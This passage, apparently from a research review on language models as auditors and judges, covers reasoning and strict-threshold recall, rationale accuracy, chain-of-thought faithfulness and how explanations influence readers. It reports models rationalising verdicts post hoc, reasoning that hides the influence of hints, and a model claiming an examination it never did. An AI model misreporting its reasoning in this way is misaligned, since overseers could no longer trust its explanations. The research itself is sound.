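| Llama 3 8B, untrained | Safety | 80.0 → 77.7 | 31.8 → 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Safety | 80.5 → 81.8 | 36.1 → 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.4 → 80.6 | 31.7 → 8.1 |
| QwQ-32B | Hallucination | 81.4 → 85.8 | 51.8 → 39.2 |
| K2-Think | Hallucination | 83.1 → 85.7 | 54.4 → 53.3 |
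| Lynx-8B | Hallucination | 71.9 → 83.0 | 46.5 → 35.4 |

Reasoning usually raised accuracy, by as much as 11 points for Lynx-8B. But it lowered average recall at the 1% limit in all 19 combinations of model and audit, including those not shown here.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are unsafe. At its own cut-off of 0.5, the trained safety model with reasoning would catch about 38 of them and wrongly reject about 145 safe messages. If it were limited to wrongly rejecting 1% of safe messages (9 or 10), it would catch only 7 unsafe ones. Without reasoning, it would catch 20 with the same number of false rejections.

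The disadvantage of reasoning shrinks as the model is allowed to reject more correct work, and for hallucinations it can disappear. Lynx-8B caught slightly more hallucinations with reasoning once it could reject 5% of the supported answers, and at 15% it caught 77.9% with reasoning and 71.6% without. In the safety audit, the trained Llama still did worse with reasoning at the 5% limit, catching 46.0% instead of 62.6%.

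### How reasoning makes errors look certain

Chegini and colleagues traced the cause by stopping the model after each token of its reasoning, asking for the label at that point and recording the probability of "Unsafe". For one harmless message, the probability started at 9% and reached 99% by the end of the reasoning. The average over all the false rejections rose in the same way, in several models and in both kinds of audit.

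A model that has just written several sentences explaining why a message is dangerous will almost certainly write "Unsafe" next. At that point, the probability mostly reflects whether the label fits the reasoning, and says much less about whether the message is really unsafe. If x is the message and t a chain of thought the model might write about it, the overall probability of a rejection is

P(reject | x) = Σ P(t | x) × P(reject | x, t)

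where the sum runs over every possible t. A model that writes one chain of thought reveals only one of the last factors. Suppose that 30% of the chains it might write would end in rejection. The sum is then about 0.3, which is a useful sign of doubt, but any single chain gives a score close to 0 or close to 1.

High scores for safe messages matter little to someone who only wants a yes or a no, but they are a serious problem for someone who needs to raise the cut-off to reduce false rejections. In an invented example, the model checks 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe messages and may reject at most 10 of the safe ones. Without reasoning, the safe messages that mislead the model score around 0.6, while many unsafe ones score above 0.8, so a cut-off of 0.8 removes nearly all the false rejections and still catches those unsafe messages. With reasoning, 100 safe messages and most of the unsafe ones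 score above 0.99. To meet the limit, the cut-off must let through at least 90 of those 100 safe messages, and any cut-off that high also lets through most of the unsafe ones.

One of the real collections, XSTest, comes close to this. At its own cut-off, the trained safety model with reasoning caught 97.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly rejected 17.9% of the safe ones. At the 1% limit, it caught none of the unsafe responses with reasoning and 78.2% without it.

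The rising probabilities are weaker evidence than they look. Chegini and colleagues averaged them over false rejections, which by definition ended above 0.5, so some rise was likely whatever reasoning does in general. They also don't show that reasoning causes more errors at the ordinary cut-off. Without reasoning, the untrained Llama 3 8B wrongly rejected 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and added only 63 new ones. The model's accuracy on safety still fell, from 80.0% to 77.7%, which implies that it missed more unsafe text.

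Extreme scores are also only part of the explanation. On their own, they would make reasoning hurt only at strict limits and would not reduce the area under the curve, which measures discrimination over all possible cut-offs. The area grew for 7 of the 10 models in the hallucination audits but shrank for 7 of the 9 in the safety audits, so reasoning usually made the safety scores slightly worse at separating safe from unsafe text overall.

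Safety training accounts for much of the largest gap. Before that training, Llama 3 8B had nearly the same recall at the 1% limit with reasoning (29.5%) as without it (31.8%). After training on examples that included written reasoning, its recall rose to 40.0% without reasoning but fell to 13.8% with it. The three reasoning models had no special safety training, yet their recall on safety was also 18 to 24 points lower with reasoning. Training models to reason may therefore make the problem worse, although the ordinary models Qwen2.5 7B and 32B also lost about 12 points.

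On other collections, reasoning improved recall at the same 1% limit. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Even at its own cut-off, it wrongly rejected only 2.4% of the supported answers, so few confident errors limited its recall. On FinanceBench, reasoning raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 89.5%, but most of the improvement did not show at the 1% limit. Recall there rose only from 10.2% to 15.8%, compared with a rise from 29.6% to 92.0% at a limit of 15% false rejections.

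### The same loss when judges give scores

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found a similar effect in an earlier experiment on a different kind of judgement. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, they had four models score answers from 1 to 9, either immediately or after writing a brief explanation, and checked whether the answer people preferred got the higher score.

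A judge normally writes only its most probable score, but it assigns some probability to each of the nine possible scores. Suppose it gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. It would write a 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6, so it rates the first slightly higher. Written scores led to many ties in the tests. When GPT-4o scored answers without an explanation, 17% of the pairs tied, and in those pairs the better answer had the higher average 72% of the time.

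Explaining first removed much of this information. GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench had a standard deviation of about 10% of the scale without an explanation and 4% with one, because the explanation had already committed the model to a particular score. When the researchers used the average score, judging without a chain of thought did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. The comparisons covered four judges, two ways of scoring and five sets of questions.

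The benefit of dropping the explanation varied with the model and the way it judged. When Llama 3.1 8B scored answers one at a time, dropping the explanation raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3%. GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points, and when the researchers used its single most probable score, GPT-4o did about a point better with the explanation. When the judges had to name the better answer instead of giving scores, the three smaller ones generally did better with a chain of thought. On one test, removing it lowered the accuracy of one of them, Prometheus-2-7B, from 75.4% to 33.4%.

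All four judges date from 2023 or 2024, and a brief explanation is much shorter than what a current reasoning model writes. The experiment measured agreement with people's preferences, so it doesn't separate missed defects from false rejections. But it supports the same explanation as the Apple study. Reasoning narrowed the range of scores in every setting Wang and colleagues measured, and it did the most harm where the method depended on that range.

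### Keeping the score useful

Chegini and colleagues ran both modes on each item and averaged the two suspicion scores with equal weight. If a safe message scores 0.99 with reasoning and 0.30 with the immediate label, the combined score is about 0.65, which falls below a cut-off of 0.8, so the message is no longer rejected. An unsafe message that scores 0.99 and 0.80 gets about 0.90 and stays above the cut-off.

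On CovidQA, the combination caught 79.2% of the unsupported answers at the 1% limit, more than either mode alone. Chegini and colleagues report that it consistently matches or beats the better mode, but their own safety results are less favourable. These are the averages for the five ordinary models:

| Model | Think Off | Think On | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 1B | 21.7% | 3.5% | 20.0% |
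| Llama 3 8B | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.5% | 21.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.6% | 30.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% |

The combination was better than Think Off by at most 1.3 points for three models and worse for the other two. However, it was more accurate than Think Off for four of the five, so a team that needs one score for both strict and looser cut-offs may still prefer it. The immediate label is so short that adding it to an audit that already uses reasoning takes little extra compute.

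Another remedy was to tell the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least a certain percentage sure. On ToxicChat, a collection of messages to a chatbot, setting this threshold at 90% raised recall with reasoning at the 1% limit from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. This narrowed the gap, but the models still did better overall without reasoning.

All of these methods require the model's token probabilities. A team that sees only the model's text can ask it to write down its confidence from 0 to 100, but this worked badly at strict limits. In a test with QwQ-32B, token probabilities gave an average recall of 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. Written confidence gave 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, and its recall was zero in several collections.

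The written numbers ranked the texts in much the same order as the token probabilities. But according to Chegini and colleagues, a model uses too few different numbers. If 3% of the safe texts get the highest score, no cut-off can reject just 1% of them. The 0-to-100 suspicion score suggested earlier for comparing prompts therefore works better for comparisons over a wide range of cut-offs than for a 1% limit on rejected safe texts.

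Based on the formula above, such a team could also run the reasoning audit several times and use the share of rejections as the score, though Chegini and colleagues did not test this. With ten runs, the score can take only eleven values, so this too may be too coarse for a very strict limit.

### Training security auditors to reason

In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to find security holes in C and C++ functions. They trained one version of each model to give only a verdict and another to write its reasoning first. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning for the training examples after it was given the right verdict and a description of the flaw.

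The harder test used vulnerable functions from real projects, most of them paired with their patched versions. The two are often nearly identical, so an auditor has to understand the flaw to tell them apart. The table shows the share of vulnerable and patched functions the models rejected, first when they gave only a verdict and then when they reasoned before deciding. The last column is calculated from these rates.

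| Model | Vulnerable code rejected | Patched code rejected | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 73.5% → 46.3% | 68.3% → 40.5% | 0.15 → 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7% → 59.8% | 67.6% → 54.0% | 0.30 → 0.15 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.4% → 49.3% | 62.5% → 43.0% | 0.28 → 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 72.4% → 53.9% | 61.1% → 47.3% | 0.31 → 0.16 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 56.7% → 52.8% | 45.8% → 49.7% | 0.28 → 0.08 |

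After training with reasoning, four of the five models rejected much less patched code but missed many more real flaws. For DeepSeek LLM, a more lenient threshold for accepting code explains the whole change. The other three also became worse at telling vulnerable code from patched code. The fifth model, DeepSeek Coder, rejected more patched code and missed more flaws. No version was good at the task, since a d′ of 0.3 is already close to guessing.

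Huang and colleagues suggest that a model required to argue for a flaw defaults to calling the code safe when it cannot complete the argument. Jin and Chen's Full prompt, which asked for the verdict first, had the opposite effect.

Training with reasoning also lowered performance in an easier test, where the acceptable functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones. Qwen3 8B caught 61.2% of the vulnerable functions instead of 84.4%, and its false rejections rose from 22.8% to 26.7%. Huang and colleagues argue that the verdict-only versions had done well by learning what vulnerable code tends to look like. When those versions were tested on patched functions, they rejected at least 94% of them. The versions that reasoned first rejected between 40% and 65%, but they also caught only 46% to 69% of the vulnerable functions, compared with about 97% for the verdict-only versions. Reasoning seems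 to have made the models rely less on appearance without enabling them to recognize the flaws themselves.

The models that reasoned first were also less affected by changes that don't alter a program's behaviour, such as renamed parameters or added comments. This may be because their scores were already lower and had less room to fall.

The result may not apply to stronger models or cleaner data. The functions came from three collections with many wrong labels, and Huang and colleagues say only that more than half of the labels in each are right. The two versions also learned from different text, so comparing them is not the same as switching reasoning on and off in a single model. Before this training, Qwen3 8B could already reason and was far more lenient, rejecting only 28.2% of the vulnerable functions and 24.8% of the patched ones. Training it with reasoning made it stricter, and training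 it on verdicts alone made it stricter still. How strict a model is when it reasons therefore depends heavily on what it learned from.

### When to switch reasoning on

Reasoning helped most on checks that require working something out, such as following a maths solution or deciding which of two difficult answers is better. It helped less where the model mainly lacked a standard to judge by. For safety judgements, a rubric helped more than reasoning did. In the security tests, the models saw only isolated functions and could not see how the rest of the program used them.

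The choice also depends on how the team uses the result. If it acts on each verdict as it comes, the loss of recall at a 1% limit may not matter, and reasoning is more accurate in most of these audits. If it ranks work by suspicion and can check only the top few items, an immediate label or a combination of both modes may work better, even if it is less accurate overall. Jayarao and colleagues suggest using the quick mode for easy cases and reasoning for hard ones, which saves money but gives the two groups different error rates.

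A team can compare the two modes on its own labelled work, but testing a strict limit on false rejections takes many correct items. With 1,000 correct items, a 1% cut-off depends on only the ten highest scores, and the actual false rejection rate at that cut-off could be from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

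## Whether the written explanation matches the verdict and the defect

Whether the model reasons before its verdict or explains it afterwards, the team gets a verdict and some text about it. That text can fail in three ways. We can illustrate them with a model that rejects the defective function from the start of the report, which has `>` where `>=` belongs.

- The rationale may not support the verdict. The model answers no, then writes that the function handles every case correctly.
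- The rationale may name the wrong defect. The model answers no and writes that the function never counts anything.
- The rationale may leave out what led to the verdict. The model answers no and correctly points to the `>`, but it would have rejected the function anyway because of a comment saying that a beginner wrote it.

A reader can tell from the reply alone whether the explanation contradicts the verdict, and can study the code to check whether the explanation names the right defect. Finding out what led the model to its verdict takes an experiment.

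### Verdicts that their own explanations contradict

Jin and Chen checked the replies to their two longer prompts for contradictions. They gave GPT-4o each verdict with its rationale and told it to ignore whether the code was correct. It had to decide only whether the rationale supported the verdict, contradicted it or was unclear. They counted contradictory and unclear rationales together as inconsistent. These are the counts for two of the models, from Direct+Explain to Full:

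| Model | HumanEval (328 programs) | MBPP (about 1,026) | QuixBugs (80) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 11 → 17 | 10 → 17 | 3 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44 → 23 | 141 → 97 | 0 → 8 |

Claude's count on MBPP rose from 60 to 89. On QuixBugs, Llama's rose from 4 to 16 and Mistral's from 2 to 18, which is more than a fifth of the programs. Gemini's count fell on the two larger collections, possibly because the Full prompt asks for an explanation only when the model answers no, so an accepted program comes with less text that could contradict the verdict.

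The type of contradiction also varied by model. GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, and 93% of these cases were rejections with a favourable explanation. Gemini contradicted itself 147 times, and 88% of these cases were acceptances with a critical explanation. Most of Llama's and Mistral's contradictions (73% and 72%) were also acceptances with a critical explanation, while Claude's were more evenly split between the two types.

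Contradictions between GPT-4o's verdicts and explanations account for few of its false rejections. Across the two prompts, it rejected about 1,090 correct programs, but it wrote a favourable explanation for only about 57 of its rejections, right or wrong. A check for contradictions would therefore have caught at most about one in twenty of the false rejections. In nearly all the others, the explanation supported the wrong verdict.

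Gemini's kind of contradiction is worse for an automated pipeline that reads only the verdict, because the pipeline discards a problem the model reported. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of models that grade students' maths, describes two similar cases, in which the grader named the student's key error but still gave too high a score. The study attributes this more to how the grader scores errors than to a failure to see them.

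A second model can look for contradictions with little compute, because it doesn't have to understand the code. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* contains a prompt for this. The explanation for a yes has to support every required part, while the explanation for a no needs to identify only one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficient. An explanation that is too vague to justify the verdict also counts as inconsistent.

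### The right verdict for the wrong defect

Jin and Chen also tested whether the rationales described the actual defects. They used only defective programs that the models had correctly rejected under the Full prompt. GPT-4o compared each rationale with two labels. The symptom label gives the visible failure, such as a wrong output, a crash or an infinite loop. The bug type gives the cause, which is missing logic, excess logic, or a misused operator, variable, value or function.

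The rationales matched the symptom in 91% to 100% of cases for every model and collection. They matched the bug type much less often:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 70.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.0% | 75.2% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.0% | 67.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 52.2% | 41.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 50.0% | 65.7% | 58.3% |

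GPT-4o rejected all 164 defective HumanEval programs under this prompt and matched the symptom in 98.2% of them, but gave the right type of bug for only about 97 of them. Some wrong diagnoses are unsurprising, because the model also rejected 73% of the correct programs. A model that reports nonexistent faults in correct code will also report them in defective code, where the verdict is right even though the explanation is wrong.

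One of Jin and Chen's examples shows how loosely both labels fit. The task is to count the digits of a number, and a function that fits the model's description of the code looks like this:

```python
def count_Digit(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 12:
        n = n // 10
        count = count + 1
    return count
```

The function should count a number's digits by removing the last digit on each pass through a loop until the number reaches 0. The loop stops at 12 instead, so the bug type is a misused value. For 12345, the number shrinks to 1234, 123 and 12, and the function returns 3 instead of 5. The model rejected the code and wrote that the loop stops before counting every digit. It gave the cause as missing logic for going through all the digits, so Jin and Chen count the symptom as right and the bug type as wrong.

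But the model had also written that the loop should continue until the number reaches 0, which is exactly the repair needed, so the wrong label would not delay a developer. The description of the symptom is less accurate than its label suggests. The model wrote that the same early stop also causes failures on two other test inputs, 11223305 and 4123459. Neither ever shrinks to 12, so the function above would loop forever on both.

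A high symptom score is therefore weak evidence of understanding, because a rationale that describes wrong results will match any defect that produces them. The bug-type score may be too harsh in cases like this one, and it also varied by bug type. Rationales matched the type for 81% of missing-logic bugs, but 55% of the rationales for excess-logic bugs gave the wrong type. A tendency to describe every defect as something missing would produce this pattern, though Jin and Chen did not test for it.

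GPT-4o graded both the consistency test and this one, and the rationales it graded included its own. It may have made some of the same misreadings it was supposed to detect, so its low count of inconsistent rationales should be treated with particular caution.

### Security flaws found for the wrong reason

*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test, because it compares each explanation with the specific cause of a known security flaw. It uses 114 publicly catalogued flaws from real projects, each with the vulnerable code, the patched version and related code, such as the functions that call the vulnerable function. Ten models had to say whether each piece of code was vulnerable and give the root cause. One prompt asked about flaws in general, and the other named the type of flaw to look for.

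GPT-5 then compared the stated cause with a reference cause compiled from the fix and the developers' discussions. People had checked the reference causes of all the flaws in the test. GPT-5 marked an explanation as wrong if it gave a different cause, named the wrong variable or function, left out an essential link or was too generic. Two of the researchers checked 400 of these decisions and found that GPT-5 had erred on 9% of the explanations it marked wrong and 1.5% of those it marked right.

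Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with wrong reasoning. The share was 34.6% under the general prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of flaw. If GPT-5 erred equally often on this subset, the corrected overall share would be about 29%.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labeled a function vulnerable. The flaw was in a call to `strncpy`, which copies text and here could read past the end of its source. But Claude attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who followed this explanation would change the wrong line and leave the vulnerability in place.

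The 30.3% comes from models that did little better than chance, giving the right verdict in only 52.5% of all replies on a set where half the code was vulnerable. A model that mostly guesses will often be right without a good reason, so a better auditor might have a much lower share. The figure also combines catches with correct acceptances of patched code, and the share can be far higher for catches alone. Under the general prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable code but identified the cause in fewer than 10% of cases, so more than seven in eight of its catches came with a wrong explanation.

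Lu and colleagues sorted the flawed explanations into twelve types of failure, in four groups:

| Group | What the model does |
| --- | --- |
| Focus | Analyses code that has nothing to do with the flaw |
| Understanding the code | Misreads how data moves, which branches run, what a block does, or what happens between functions |
| Logic | Ignores evidence against its conclusion, mistakes a surface feature for the cause, assumes something false, or contradicts itself |
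| Generation | Invents code, builds far-fetched attacks, or adds boilerplate |

In each of the ten models, the most common flaws in the explanations were errors of understanding and logic. Fabrication was less common, and often even less so in the more advanced models. Most of the flawed explanations discussed real code but were wrong about it, so checking that the quoted lines exist is not enough to catch them.

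Even the good explanations depended partly on how the code looked. The researchers changed details such as variable names in 100 simple test programs, leaving the flaws intact. They scored each model's reasoning from 0 to 100, based on how many flaws it explained correctly and how many of its reports were sound. The average score fell from 53 to 27 under the general prompt. In a separate exploratory test, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which can look up the rest of a project themselves, scored 78 and 81. Such agents may explain their findings considerably better than the ten models did.

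Outside security, the evidence is similar but more limited. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a correct answer and one with a planted error. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checked whether the rationale for each correct choice identified the error. On a set of hard items, the share of rationales that did ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini's true share could be anywhere from 11% to 78%, probably because the test covered only about a dozen rationales per judge. Li and colleagues call the measure exploratory. The results support the view that correct verdicts on hard items often lack a good reason, but they are too imprecise to rank the judges.

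### Whether the reasoning led to the verdict

A rationale can name the real defect and still misreport how the model reached its verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions for this:

- Relevance: each step matters to the conclusion. If the model would give the same answer after someone replaced a step with its opposite, the step is irrelevant.
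- Dependence: the conclusion depends on the written reasoning and not on some hidden influence.
- Completeness: the reasoning mentions every factor that was critical to the conclusion.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows the proper standards, such as those of logic. They apply this condition more loosely, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain the mistakes.

A post-hoc rationalisation is an unfaithful explanation in which the model reaches an answer for one reason and then writes an argument based on another. Even reasoning written before the verdict can be a rationalisation if the model was already likely to give that verdict when it began writing.

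To test for this, researchers change something that should not matter and see whether the answer or the explanation changes. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) did this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with five small open models that compared summaries of a document. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other by the same model, and the researchers changed only the labels that said whether a language model or an older program had written each one.

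When the researchers showed swapped labels and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. Even when swapped labels left the verdict unchanged, about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's used language that fitted the label. For the other three models, the share was 10% or less.

The paper also reports that when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under its formula, unrelated texts would score 0.5, so these scores would mean that two explanations of the same verdict are less alike than unrelated texts. That is hard to believe, and the changed verdicts are better evidence.

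Tapwal and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the judges to first consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made little difference, and they still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts. Having them write notes with quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone, reduced the changes to between 5% and 22%. With this method, the judges also called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs a tie. Ties are sensible for paraphrases, but they leave few preferences for a label to change. The paper gives no confidence intervals and covers only summaries.

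### Rationalisation without any planted cue

Rationalisation also happens on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. The second question in each pair reversed the first, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" The models had to reason step by step before answering, and they answered each question ten times.

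In one pair of questions, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, the same reasoning should have led to a yes. The model answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable until you compare the two. In a longer run, the model answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the reversed question 126 times.

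The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model favoured yes or no across that whole group of questions, and its errors went in that direction. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

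In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model cited different facts but kept the same line of argument. The different wording might have led it to recall different facts, which would not be rationalisation. But in about 18% of the unfaithful pairs, it used the same facts and argued differently, which a difference in recall can't explain. The researchers also found signs of the lean inside the model before it began to reason.

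The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging for audits, which also usually end in a yes or a no, but they do not carry over directly. The test used short factual questions and detects only one kind of hidden influence. Arcuschin and colleagues found another kind in competition maths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried a single example that failed, then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out the remaining cases. The final answer was right, but the model had shown no such examination. When the researchers asked the same model about that step in a separate conversation, it called the step invalid. A model that writes in an audit that it has checked every edge case may likewise have tried only one.

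### The dispute over hint tests

Much of the evidence against faithfulness comes from tests in which researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the hint changes the model's answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, they count the reasoning as unfaithful. In one experiment cited by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

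Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such reasoning may be incomplete without being false, because a model does many calculations in parallel and a few sentences can't report them all. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. So reasoning that never mentioned the hint had still affected the answer.

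They also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the hint in at least one of 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was a mark on the correct option or a piece of hidden formatting, extra attempts made little difference for any model.

This reply only partly helps someone reading an audit. If every question were alike, a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts would require only about 13% of individual attempts to mention it, and the reader normally sees one attempt. Reasoning can also pass on a hint's influence without revealing it. Suppose the comment "correct code" makes a model less critical, so it writes a lenient analysis that leads to a yes. The analysis did affect the verdict, but the reader still doesn't learn about the comment.

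The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, that an explanation need not report every calculation, and that models may need written reasoning to do hard tasks. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all reasoning is faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that most of the responses they studied were faithful.

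### What a rationale can be used for

Faithfulness matters to a reader who wants to predict how the auditor will judge the next program, because that depends on what actually drives its verdicts. To fix the current program, the reader needs only an accurate description of the defect. If a model writes that the digit counter returns 3 for 12345, anyone can run the function to check, regardless of what led the model to its verdict.

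It is therefore best to treat a rationale as a claim to check. Checking works better for rejections than for acceptances, because a rejection needs only one real defect and a specific finding shows where to look. An acceptance implies that the work has no defects, and a model can write a convincing account of the parts it understood while missing the one that fails. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that reasoning is more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a correct one.

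A bad explanation is a reason to doubt the verdict, but it doesn't prove the verdict wrong. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, a quarter of the replies with flawed reasoning still had the right verdict. If a developer disproves the finding behind a rejection, the code may still contain another defect, so it needs a new audit before anyone accepts it.

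## How explanations sway the people and models who read them

Most explanations are read by someone or something, such as a developer deciding whether to act on a finding or a second model checking the first. An explanation helps that reader if it raises agreement with correct verdicts and lowers agreement with wrong ones. In most experiments with people, explanations raise agreement with correct and wrong verdicts alike.

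### What readers miss in flawed reasoning

Park and colleagues, who tested prompts that name the errors to look for, also showed people flawed reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning and moral verdict. The reasoning was either sound or contained one planted omission, contradiction or invented detail. The researchers also varied its tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in the confident one. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

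Readers reported an error in 69% of the reasoning chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with an omission. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound chains. Readers who missed a planted error gave the model an average trust rating of 3.12, almost the same as readers of sound reasoning (3.23), while those who noticed it gave 1.99.

How readily people reported errors depended heavily on the verdict. The researchers had paired each situation with both verdicts, one that matched the benchmark's label and one that did not:

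| Reasoning | Error reported, right verdict | Error reported, wrong verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict was wrong, people reported more errors of every kind, including in reasoning with no planted error. For contradictions, c fell from about 0.8 to −0.15, meaning people were much readier to report them, while the small drop in d′ could be chance. Some of the 27% may have been right, since reasoning that ends in a wrong verdict probably contains an error somewhere. Still, the pattern suggests that people look less carefully for flaws in an argument when they accept its conclusion. A developer who is sure that some code works may criticize a poor rationale for rejecting it but miss the flaws in an equally poor one for accepting it.

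A confident tone also made people report fewer errors. They reported an error in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, though they trusted the model equally with neutral and confident wording. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording makes readers scrutinize reasoning less. But these averages seem to include the sound chains, because the average for flawed chains alone would be about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made readers more lenient without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed.

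### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied whether there was an explanation at all. They gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, together with an answer from a fictional AI system. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The last column is the average accuracy over right and wrong answers, calculated from the other two:

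| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so when people saw only an answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. All the links were real and mostly accurate, so the result may not hold for a system that invents its sources.

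Some explanations contained evidence that the answer was wrong. One answer said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, 69.7% of people agreed with the answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. This comes from only three questions, but it is a reason not to edit a rationale for consistency before showing it to someone.

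Longer explanations make people more confident in a model's answer but no better at judging whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. People gave higher estimates after long explanations than after short ones, and higher estimates after short ones than after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". A right answer got a higher estimate than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the bare statement, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the two results could be due to chance.

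The models' own probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, at 75% to 78%. When the wording matched those probabilities, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when the model's probability was low, people's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and the participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check an explanation, unlike a developer reading about familiar code.

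### Reviewers who read a model's findings

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied a situation closer to an audit. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, with help from another model that had already checked them. This checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups.

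They concentrated on 280 sentences about which the checker was unsure. It was right about 60.5% of these, and people working alone were right about 69.3%. These are the effects of four displays compared with no help:

| What people saw | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search results and quotations | Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No clear change (61.5% to 64.0%) |
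| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | Accuracy rose to 86% | Accuracy fell |
| Verdict and confidence only | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell |
| Two full outputs arguing opposite sides | No clear change | No clear change |

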